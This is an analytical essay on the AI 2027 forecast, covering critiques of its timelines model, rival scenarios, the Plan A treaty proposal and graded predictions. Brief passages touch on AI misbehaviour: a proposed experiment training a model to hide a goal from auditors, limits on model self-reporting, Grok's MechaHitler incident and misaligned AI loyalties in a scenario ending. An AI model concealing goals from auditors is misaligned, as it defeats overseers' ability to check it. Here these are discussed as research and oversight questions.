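Both sides accept that past data cannot settle whether doublings of the time horizon keep getting faster. METR found that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026, but a single change to a faster steady pace would look the same. A better test will come if horizons on a fixed set of tasks pass several weeks. On Lifland's account, doublings should then become noticeably quicker, even after allowing for AI's help with research. If they do not, the main remaining argument for ever-faster doublings will apply only to horizons too long to matter.

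### Whether to use a model this weak

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of such a model. A physicist would first want strong theoretical reasons for its structure or a good match with existing data, and titotal thought it had neither. titotal did not mind rough models as an exercise, but objected to people presenting them as rigorous research, and advised making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. titotal also declined to offer a rival model, because it would probably be just as shaky.

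The authors replied that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Lifland gave the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. People who enrol while refusing to think about AGI are acting as if it were far away. The authors saw intuition alone as the alternative to a model. In another post, the AI Futures Project describes people taking in the many arguments about what current AI lacks and then making up their own minds. The authors thought it was better to combine intuition with a model, much as armed forces learn from war games that cannot predict a war.

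*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agreed with the advice to make robust plans but found it hard to apply. Someone who spreads their probability of AGI arriving evenly over the next thousand years is extremely uncertain, and so is someone who gives some weight to the short forecasts of AI companies' staff, yet they should plan very differently. A defender of AI 2027 who works on AI governance added that a robust plan may not exist, since someone expecting AGI within a few years might try to join the current government, while someone expecting it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert. A reader on LessWrong suggested that titotal's advice amounts to considering a set of plausible probabilities and choosing the plan with the best worst case. The reader thought some hedging of this kind was wise, but that building a probabilistic model was still better than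 not building one.

The harm the flawed model could do depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and saves $10,000 if a Superhuman Coder arrives by the end of 2027. It is worth taking if the chance is above 10%, so the original 55% and the corrected 30% lead to the same choice. A $4,000 precaution would be worth taking at 55% but not at 30%, so the error would have cost money. A weak model can reasonably guide decisions that its likely errors wouldn't change. By that standard, AI 2027's model supported cheap preparations for early AGI but was a poor basis for expensive ones that would be wasted if AGI came later.

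It is less clear that the model improved on its authors' judgment. Lifland's overall forecast was already 2030 when the time-horizon method still gave August 2027, because Lifland expected factors the method left out to cause delays on balance. The corrected method gave a date close to that forecast. Lifland's judgment limited the effect of the model's errors, and there is little sign that the model corrected any errors of Lifland's. A commenter on titotal's critique said that if people choose both the type of curve and its settings by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland replied that the forecasters had tried not to adjust the inputs to fit their existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. Lifland added that building the model had still changed both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts.

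Others saw the model as a check on the scenario rather than its source. This is closer to how the team worked, though readers could easily have missed it. Lifland hesitated to add a prominent warning because he worried that people would dismiss a forecast that was still informative. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The tone of the dispute also bothered some readers. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi was grateful for the substance of titotal's work but objected to titotal calling the model "bad" in the title.

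There is a stronger case for publishing the model than for relying on it. If AI 2027 had offered only an intuition that 2027 was plausible, titotal would have had no formula to run backwards and Johnson would have had no assumption about research to question. A model also gives figures for the years before a Superhuman Coder arrives, so forecasters can test whether modelling improves their predictions. They could write down their unaided predictions of next year's time horizon and coding uplift before running the model, publish both sets with ranges, and see which scores better.

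## Rival scenarios and which of their claims can be tested

titotal declined to build a rival timelines model but did write a rival story, as did several other readers of AI 2027. Unlike most critics, some of these writers committed themselves to dated events of their own, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in late 2026, which can fail to happen just as AI 2027's can.

### What the call for scenarios produced

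The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario but does not seem to have published a list of winners. Outsiders therefore have to infer its standard from the older scenarios it said would have qualified: *A History of The Future*, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *AI and Leviathan*.

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, far more attention than its authors had expected. Lifland told AXRP that the response was disappointing given that attention. Some people submitted scenarios, but they "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped", and little good work built on the original.

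At least three rival scenarios appeared within two months of AI 2027. Yitz (2025), whom Kokotajlo's team called Yitzi, published the first, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, three days after AI 2027. Ånestrand (2025) wrote *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a more chaotic story that branches off from AI 2027 in mid-2026. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) answered the call for alternatives with *A Medium Scenario*, in which AI transforms work and social life but does not become superintelligent.

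| | AI 2027 | Yitz | Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain spends heavily on data centres | Economic collapse, which some call a second Great Depression | Businesses begin using agents that still need checking |
| Late 2026 | AI keeps improving at coding and speeds up AI research | China invades Taiwan, and engineers destroy the main factory of the chipmaker TSMC | Hiring for knowledge work has fallen by more than two-thirds |
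| Early 2027 | AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, then becomes a Superhuman Coder | AI triples the speed of research | AI can do most office jobs but not AI research |
| Late 2027 | Superintelligence | Progress slows to a crawl for lack of chips | Young people can find few good jobs |

### Shocks that stop the chips

Yitz's *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* accepts most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. The events it set for dates that have now passed, a depression in 2025 and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, have not happened. The scenario's later slowdown depends on the invasion, because new factories would take more than four years to build and nobody could train much larger models in the meantime. Without the invasion, the scenario gives no reason for progress to stop in late 2027.

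One technical detail in Yitz's story has proved fairly accurate. Yitz wrote that AI in late 2026 would manage roughly a day's work before its performance deteriorated, and METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, or a little over three working days. But this is no reason to prefer Yitz's story to AI 2027, because their technical assumptions are mostly the same. Both also have AI tripling the speed of research in early 2027, so that event would not help to choose between them either.

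Yitz did not think the story was the most likely future and meant it only to show that superhuman AI this decade was not inevitable. The AI 2027 team largely agreed. In their example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have an independent 30% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 66%, so a story that assumes the likely outcome for each, and leaves out all three, can still be too fast.

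| Number of shocks | Probability | Delay if each costs two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | None |
| One | 44.1% | Two years |
| Two | 18.9% | Four years |
| Three | 2.7% | Six years |

The median delay here is two years. But a writer who wants the most likely combination will leave out every shock, because no shocks has a 34.3% chance, compared with 14.7% for a crash and no other shock. AI 2027 gives this as one reason its medians are later than its modal year.

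The assumption that the shocks are independent is doubtful. In Yitz's story, a trade war cuts America off from Taiwanese chips, American politicians then care less about Taiwan, and China invades. Suppose a crash has a 30% chance, a war has a 50% chance after a crash, and unrest has a 60% chance after both. The chance of all three is then 9%, more than three times the figure for independent shocks. AI Futures Project's own role-playing exercises went less smoothly than its story. The team reports that players sometimes invaded Taiwan, and that in a few exercises the conflict grew into a third world war.

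### Limits on what AI can learn

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues disagree with AI 2027 about the technology itself, which makes their scenario the more useful rival. They separate three things that people often treat as one: how long a task AI can handle, how reliably it works, and how well it solves difficult new problems. In their scenario, developers largely solve task length and reliability by spring 2027, but difficult new problems prove much harder, and about 4% of people are still clearly smarter than the best models.

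On this view, time horizons could keep growing quickly without AI taking over AI research. Another METR record would fit both scenarios, so AI's ability to do original work is the better test. In *A Medium Scenario*, most leading models in the winter of 2026–27 are slightly less intelligent than an ordinary smart person, which is very hard to reconcile with AI helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A defender could reply that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers, but the scenario also has AI struggling at the frontier of other fields.

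The predictions about jobs also look too dramatic. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a serious gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the predicted two-thirds fall in hiring for all knowledge work. The scenario's forecast of 6% unemployment this winter will be easy to check, but a correct result would be hard to interpret because an ordinary recession could also produce it.

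Some of the scenario's most specific claims are about social media. In the scenario, teenagers spend 55% more time on it by summer 2027 than they did before AI began generating most of the content. Researchers could measure this, but AI 2027 has no competing figure, so the result would show only whether Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues were right on that point. They expected to be wrong about details and probably about larger matters. Their boldest claim, made before the story begins, is that AI is nearly certain to have at least as large an effect as the scenario describes within five to ten years.

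A set of scenarios without probabilities is harder to test than a single forecast. The European think tank CFG wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good data and investors lose interest, so progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. METR found instead that time horizons were doubling faster than before. But CFG's *The future of AI* presents the scenarios as ways to test policies, and because the set has ten endings and no probabilities, a failure in one scenario does not count against the whole set.

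Even rough probabilities would fix this. Suppose CFG had given each scenario 20%, and had judged continued rapid progress through late 2026 to be 5% likely under "Plateau" and 50% likely under the others. The probability of "Plateau" would now be

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 2.4%

Readers could then see how much CFG had learned, and policymakers could see which plans to stop preparing.

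### Slopworld

titotal's story has a disaster but no superintelligence. A company called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot that produces attractive, badly designed buildings. Other companies do the same to doctors, teachers and scientists, because investors need AI to take over jobs before it is good enough. People come to rely on the chatbots for their opinions, and the remaining experts can't keep up with the mistakes. Finally an AI warning system takes some escaped balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

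*Slopworld 2035* begins with a disclaimer that the story is not a forecast and probably won't happen. It has hardly any dates. In the story, the AI boom intensifies in the late 2020s, and Gavin Newsom wins a presidential election. The clearest disagreement with AI 2027 is that there is no intelligence explosion; titotal rejects the idea itself, not just its timing.

titotal's commentary after the story is easier to test, and parts of it have aged badly. One point was that language models did poorly on mathematical olympiad problems they had not seen before, which titotal took as a sign of what might happen in other fields. AI has since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. titotal also noted, correctly at the time, that forecasting bots had not beaten the best people in well-run competitions, but they now match or beat them on ordinary questions. And titotal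 thought it wrong to take seriously a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and help to double the human lifespan. AI has since proved such theorems. The novels and the lifespan are still open.

None of this refutes titotal's main worry, which is that people will trust AI with work it can't do. Better models might make this worse if trust grows faster than reliability. We could compare the two stories by classifying the most serious AI accidents of the next two years according to whether the AI failed at the job people gave it or competently did something nobody wanted. titotal's story suggests that most will be failures, while AI 2027 suggests a growing share of the second kind. Investigators would have to agree on the categories first, since an agent that deletes a database could belong in either.

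titotal also objected to mixing fiction with forecasts. Readers of a story suspend disbelief, which is the wrong frame of mind for judging a prediction, and a story has to state that one thing happened when the writer believes several were possible. Lifland valued the same quality for the opposite reason, telling AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Both are probably right, which is a good reason for the authors of a scenario to publish probabilities separately.

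### AI as normal technology

The main rival to the story told in AI 2027 is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology. On this view, the speed of change will depend more on those delays than on the models' abilities.

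In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project replied that the main disagreement was over a single prediction. The team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thereby become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, renamed AI as Normal Technology, published a guide in September 2025 explaining why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

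Two months later the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The statement sets out what they and their co-authors agreed on. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

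| Subject | What both sides accept | AI 2027's authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could beat experts on the main existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | Some of these scores are good evidence of how near automated AI research is | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job |
| Everyday errands | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
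| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | More likely than not within ten years | Not soon, and people will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI that does AI research | Dangerous if it happens in secret | Leads to an intelligence explosion | Runs into limits outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data |

They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems. Governments can act on these without knowing who is right. But early events that both sides expect don't help anyone decide between the two views.

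Waiting to see whether strong AGI arrives would be a slow way to test the rival forecasts. Lifland's median for it at the time was 2035, which means he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then. Suppose a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor gave it a 5% chance. If 2035 ends without strong AGI, the likelihood ratio in the follower's favour will be 95 to 50, or less than two to one, after ten years.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful because AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis a year after the statement. The statement doesn't define whether mathematics counts as science or how much human help "independently" allows. If the proof does count, both sides were wrong, but perhaps not equally, since the AI 2027 team had said they only barely agreed that AI would be this limited in early 2029. Neither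 side published a probability, but if the team had given such a discovery a 30% chance by the end of 2026 and their opponents had given it 5%, the proof would favour the team's view by six to one.

### Where the two views could separate sooner

According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. With a few weeks left, nobody has defined "worked". The definition would have to include reliability, since the joint statement compares AI with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London. A benchmark that reports average success would show little difference between an assistant that completes 95% of errands correctly and one that completes 99%, but the first has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰)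 of getting through twenty errands without a mistake and the second has an 82% chance.

Philip of AI Explained, who criticised AI 2027 soon after its release, made a similar point in an exchange that Kokotajlo and colleagues published. He expected AI to be superhuman on all public benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but to keep some odd weaknesses where the necessary data belong to specialist companies that know what the data are worth. A company could test this cheaply by giving the same model two equally difficult sets of tasks, one resembling public benchmarks and the other depending on the company's private records and habits. If Philip is right, the gap between the scores should persist, whereas AI 2027 implies that it should shrink quickly as models get better at learning on the job.

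A reader of the joint statement suggested looking at how many examples an AI needs to learn a task. If real-world feedback is the bottleneck, an AI might need 10,000 attempts before it could handle complicated travel bookings. If it needed only ten, Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting slow progress would be much weaker. This number is easy to measure and doesn't require agreement on a definition of AGI.

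The same reader asked what would follow if AI did 60 to 70% of AI research tasks but people still had to supply the important new ideas. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if AI does 70% of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes at most about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). METR's study of Anthropic implied a speed-up of about 1.7 in autumn 2026, which is consistent with either side's view. A measured speed-up of five or ten would mean that AI was also doing much of the creative part, or making people much faster at it.

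In a passage that Asterisk reprinted, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They still expected outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence. A full test would therefore need each side to predict when AI will speed up research by, say, five times, and how much more capable the best models will be a year after that. The signatories were still working together on measures that could distinguish their two futures.

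### Turning a story into questions

Metaculus has tried to make AI 2027 testable by asking the public to forecast parts of it. Its series of questions covers AI's abilities, the race between countries and government oversight. AI 2027's authors suggested questions, and Metaculus invited forecasters to propose more. The resulting probabilities come from people who did not write the scenario, and most rival scenarios have no such forecasts.

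The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, used the same method for AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that run to 2035. In one, people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful tools that don't act on their own. In the other, called d/acc, decentralised groups develop technology with an emphasis on defence. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers the scenarios for criticism and stress-testing, not as predictions.

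Metaculus wrote questions about milestones in both futures, and Foresight Institute offered a total of $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. The average of $625 each is more than the minimum AI 2027 promised for changing its authors' minds. Paying for comments makes sense when the answers are years away, and a good comment may reveal that a question is ambiguous. But the prize rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts, so a winner's forecasts could all turn out to be wrong.

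Writing a resolution criterion always changes the claim. The questions in this table are invented, to show how.

| Claim in a scenario | A question that could stand in for it | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the leading American model (AI 2027) | Will the US government publicly accuse China of stealing a leading model by the end of 2027? | A theft that nobody detects or admits counts as "no" |
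| The loss of TSMC's factory halts progress (Yitz) | Will TSMC's output fall by half in any quarter before 2028? | An earthquake counts as "yes", and progress might continue anyway |
| AI research resists automation (Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues) | Will METR's next estimate of the speed-up at a leading company be below 2? | AI could automate much of the work without doubling its speed |
| Tools provide the benefits of AGI (AI Pathways) | Will US regulators approve a drug designed with AI by 2030? | An autonomous agent might have designed it |

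When a scenario is split into separate forecasting questions, the greatest loss is usually the connection between events. In AI 2027, automated coding leads to theft, and theft leads to a tighter race. Forecasts of each event alone do not show whether forecasters believe in those causal links. Suppose they give automated coding by the end of 2027 a 30% chance and a publicly confirmed theft a 20% chance. The probability of both could be anything from zero to 20%. Asking how likely theft is if coding is automated would determine that probability. If the answer is 50%, the chance of both is 15%, and forecasters think that automation makes theft much more likely. If the answer is 20%, they see no connection, and AI 2027 could be right about both events but wrong that one led to the other.

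Conditional questions have a drawback, since Metaculus would have to void this one if nobody automated coding. Questions also tend to be about things that are easy to observe, such as a company's public benchmark scores. The race ending of AI 2027 depends on the loyalties of the AI a company uses internally, which are not public.

### Plan A and the claims inside a wish

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, a long scenario about what it thinks governments should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, not another prediction. In the story the United States and China agree to slow AI development. From 2030 they count AI chips, install monitoring devices in each other's data centres and require companies to publish their research. Each keeps its newest chips within the other's reach, so a country that broke the agreement could quickly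 lose them. Later they pause development of more capable AI for several years.

Many critics attacked the premise. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought the assumption that America would make only good decisions was so fantastic that smaller problems hardly mattered. Readers also asked how the plan would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected, and which president could make such a deal, since it had taken a Republican, Richard Nixon, to open relations with China. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the plan was meant as careful analysis rather than persuasion, and he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling.

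These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will carry out the plan, but they do not affect its conditional forecasts of what would happen if governments did. Before the release, Lifland agreed with AXRP's host that the new scenario would reverse the approach of AI 2027's slowdown ending. That ending combined a forecast of what governments would do with a hope for luck with alignment, while the new scenario would combine a forecast of technical progress with a hope for good government.

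The clearest conditional forecast concerns a branch in which China cheats on the agreement by secretly continuing to develop AGI. To win, the project must stay hidden and progress fast enough. The authors put the chance of both at less than 10% and conclude that China would not find it worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog objected that slowing America down could itself be a goal, so signing the agreement and cheating would benefit China whatever happened, and the true figure must be well above 10%.

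This objection is based on a confusion between the chance that China would try to cheat and the chance that it would succeed. It is also weaker than it seems as evidence that China would try. If China wants to slow America down, signing the agreement achieves that without a secret project, and cheating would put that benefit at risk because America would speed up again if it found out.

Another reader asked a more damaging question, which was why the hidden project would need more than ten years for work that a racing company could do in one. By that reader's calculation, the project would need until about 2043 to match top human experts, although a company racing from 2030 would reach superintelligence in 2031. The answer matters because a project that takes longer is more likely to be caught. If inspectors have the same chance d of finding it each year, the chance that it stays hidden for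 n years is (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Chance of detection each year | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 51% |
| 10% | 73% | 25% |
| 20% | 51% | 5% |

If a hidden project needs 13 years and has a 10% chance of being detected each year, its overall chance of success is below 10% as long as a project that stays hidden has less than a 39% chance of making enough progress. If it needs only three years, that 39% falls to 14%. The plan's estimate therefore depends on a chip shortage slowing the hidden project enormously. Researchers can investigate this now by giving a team a small fraction of a leading company's computing power and all of its published methods, then measuring how far behind the team falls. Governments could also hide a test site and see whether inspectors find it.

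Several other objections are mainly about chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog expected new kinds of analogue hardware to become more common between 2030 and 2035, and to run a model as capable as today's best on about 20 watts. If that happened, people could no longer tell who had powerful AI by counting data centres. The prediction includes a date and a quantity, so it is easier to test than most complaints about the plan's politics.

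Readers of the same blog questioned whether inspectors could trust what they learned from an AI's internal workings. One cited research that Anthropic published in July 2026, which found that a model can report on less than a tenth of its activity. An audit limited to that part could miss a good deal. Developers can test this concern, too, before there is a treaty. They can train a model to conceal a harmless goal, give auditors the access that Plan A would allow, and count how often the auditors find the goal.

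The plan also relies on open publication to weaken companies' incentive to invent better algorithms, since they could no longer profit from keeping discoveries secret. A critic replied that companies had freely published many of the most important discoveries, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If secrecy was never the main incentive, open publication may do little to slow research, and it would help a hidden project keep up. A first test would be to compare how fast algorithms improved when companies published freely with how fast they improved in more recent, secretive years, allowing for the much larger sums that companies now spend.

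## Checking AI 2027 against events

AI 2027's story begins in mid-2025, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted, so a value of 1 means progress is on schedule. A simple way to estimate it is to divide the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time the change took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Two or three months of predicted progress therefore took six or seven, which gives a multiplier between 0.3 and 0.5. The authors'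 figure was 0.44.

They graded 15 quantities, seven of which concerned computing power. The mean of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. They instead combined the items within each category first and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Computing power was mostly on pace, so counting it seven times raised the result. For example, if those seven items averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged only about 53% to produce an overall mean of 75%.

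The authors had a good reason to average by category. They are mostly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure abilities directly. The choice also made their scenario look less accurate, so it is hard to accuse them of choosing the method to improve their result. Still, AI 2027 had not committed them to either method.

### From a pace to a date

In the story, takeoff lasts from the start of 2027 to the end, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. The authors divided both numbers by the pace:

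21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The same calculation with the other averages shows how much depends on the method.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% (the headline figure) | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% (mean of all items) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of all items) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

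This calculation holds only if the pace measured over nine months continues for years. But progress may be behind schedule because it started late, not because it is slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, nine months cover about six months of the story, so by the end of 2025 the world had roughly reached the story's late September. If progress then matched the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin only three months late, in April 2027.

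The calculation also lengthens takeoff from 12 months to about 18. Events in 2025 are poor evidence for a longer takeoff, because AI was contributing little to research then, whereas during takeoff it does nearly all the research. Kokotajlo's own median for the length of takeoff was about a year.

The authors adjusted this result because they expected growth in computing power and in the research workforce to slow. The adjustment moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It leaves out the possibility that AI will design better hardware, which would make the dates earlier.

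### Benchmarks, money and time horizons

Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score was 72% when AI 2027 was published, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The largest training run was probably behind the prediction, since the authors believed that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

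Growth in time horizons was either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve counted as the prediction. Compared with a typical simulated run that reached a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace. Compared with the curve on AI 2027's website, which titotal had shown was misdrawn, it was growing at 0.66 times the expected pace. If everything else moved at the same pace as time horizons, takeoff would start in December 2026 by the first comparison and in November 2027 by the second.

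The authors were right to report both numbers. The simulated run is closer to what their model implied, but the public had only seen the other curve. The authors thought predictions from their newer model would have scored between the two.

The same ambiguity affects the forecast for 2026. In a typical run of the old model, 80% horizons reached about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while on a hand-drawn path in the newer model they reached about a working year. One reader of the AI Futures Project's grades asked which figure was the prediction, since the second is about 17 times the first.

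Public models look likely to miss both. METR's November figure, for 50% success, was 27 hours. Even if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would take almost eight months to reach three working weeks (120 hours). The tasks had changed by then, but the gap is large. Naam adds that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 projected.

### Uplift and METR's developer trial

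Uplift in AI research scored worst, with a pace of 17%, in large part because of a randomised trial that METR published three months after AI 2027.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take. Chance then decided whether they could use AI for each one. Fixing the tasks beforehand meant that AI could not improve the result merely by producing more code or encouraging people to split up their work. The researchers measured

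average time with AI / average time without AI − 1

and got +19%. AI had made the programmers slower.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The slowdown may not apply to many other programmers. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, the programmers already knew them very well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The plausible range for the effect ran from 2% to 39% slower. But the programmers overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80), which is a serious problem for anyone who estimates uplift by asking people. In a later survey, the median answer from Anthropic's technical staff was a coding uplift of 2. If they overestimated by the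 same factor, the true figure would be about 1.3.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both results were also consistent with a small slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, which paid a third of the previous hourly rate, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

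Leaving out even one task can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it. If the programmer leaves out the long task, AI appears to save no time.

The AI Futures Project responded to the first trial by lowering its estimate of uplift in early 2025. It thought uplift had risen a good deal by the end of the year, but only to about the level it had originally estimated for the beginning, so uplift had hardly moved relative to the original path.

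Suppose, for illustration, that AI 2027 had put the speed-up at 10% in April and predicted 25% by December, but its authors now think it was 3% in April and 12% in December. The speed-up would have risen nine points, or 60% of the predicted 15. Measured from the original 10%, it would have risen only two points, or 13%. The actual 17% score is likewise mostly a correction to the authors' estimate for April 2025. Kokotajlo called this grade harsh. It is harsh as a measure of speed, but fair as a measure of how well the authors understood the present when they wrote.

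A deeper weakness of the grade is that nobody observed the outcome, so the authors were comparing one of their estimates with another. By November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

### The descriptive predictions

The authors also checked the text for 2025 sentence by sentence. Some sentences were almost certain to be correct. For instance, AI 2027 explains that developers first train a model to predict text and then train it to follow a written specification. The authors noted that this was already true at publication and called it "an easy one", so it should not count in the scenario's favor.

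The predictions about AI agents were better tests. AI 2027 described personal assistants that could order food but struggled to attract users, and coding agents that were beginning to change their profession. Both predictions came true. ChatGPT's agent, released in July 2025, was not widely used, while Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September. The authors also gave themselves credit for predicting agents that act like employees, though they admitted that not many people were giving agents instructions through Slack or Teams, as people do in the scenario.

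Other sentences were too vague to grade firmly. The scenario has companies updating their models "frequently", which one reader took to mean every day or week and graded B or B−. The authors replied that the story does not introduce continual learning until early 2027. They were also unsure about their prediction that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would stop unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler, partly because of what users wrote and partly on its own.

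AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about the race between companies. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors put the real lead at zero to two months. The reader doubted that any company was ahead, since different ones were better at different things, and complained that the authors had not named the leader. Max Harms had challenged them on this point, among others, at the start, and his view was much closer to what happened in 2025.

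The same reader noticed a failure that the authors had left out. In AI 2027 the leading company seems to use its best model privately for months, whereas customers in 2025 were getting new coding models soon after the companies had them. An author agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it. (Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months later, so the prediction may simply have been early.)

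A more awkward objection concerned Agent-1, which should have an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, according to a graph the authors had published. No such model existed at the end of 2025, yet the authors marked most of the sentences about Agent-1 as correct. Many of those sentences describe any good model of the period, so they could be true even though no model had reached Agent-1's time horizon.

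### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders who measured the pace in 2025 got very different answers. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, one month late. That is five months of the story's progress in six months, a pace of about 83%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* guessed that agents would take six months to reach levels on two benchmarks that the scenario had allowed three months for. It suggested doubling the whole timeline, which implies a pace of 50%. The AI 2027 authors' own figure of 65% lies between the two.

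The most thorough outside check is a tracker run by someone in Hamburg who helps businesses adopt AI and has no connection with AI 2027's authors. AI agents gather evidence on 53 predictions, and the maintainer approves each change to a prediction's status. The results after about a year were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
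| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The maintainer added up the first three rows and reported that 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, were on schedule or better. The same table also gives 61% if the nine predictions that nobody could test yet are left out, and 87% if the "emerging" ones are left out too.

The tracker has no status for a prediction that has failed. Its worst grade is "behind", so a prediction that will never come true looks the same as one that will come true next month. This is a reasonable way to follow a scenario that is still unfolding, but it cannot show that events are taking a different course.

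The tracker's maintainer thought risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example was Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026. The tracker matched this with Agent-2, so it counted the event as almost a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched Mythos's hacking with a passage about Agent-1 set in late 2025, which would make the same event several months late. In a long enough scenario, a grader can often find one passage that makes an event early and another that makes it late.

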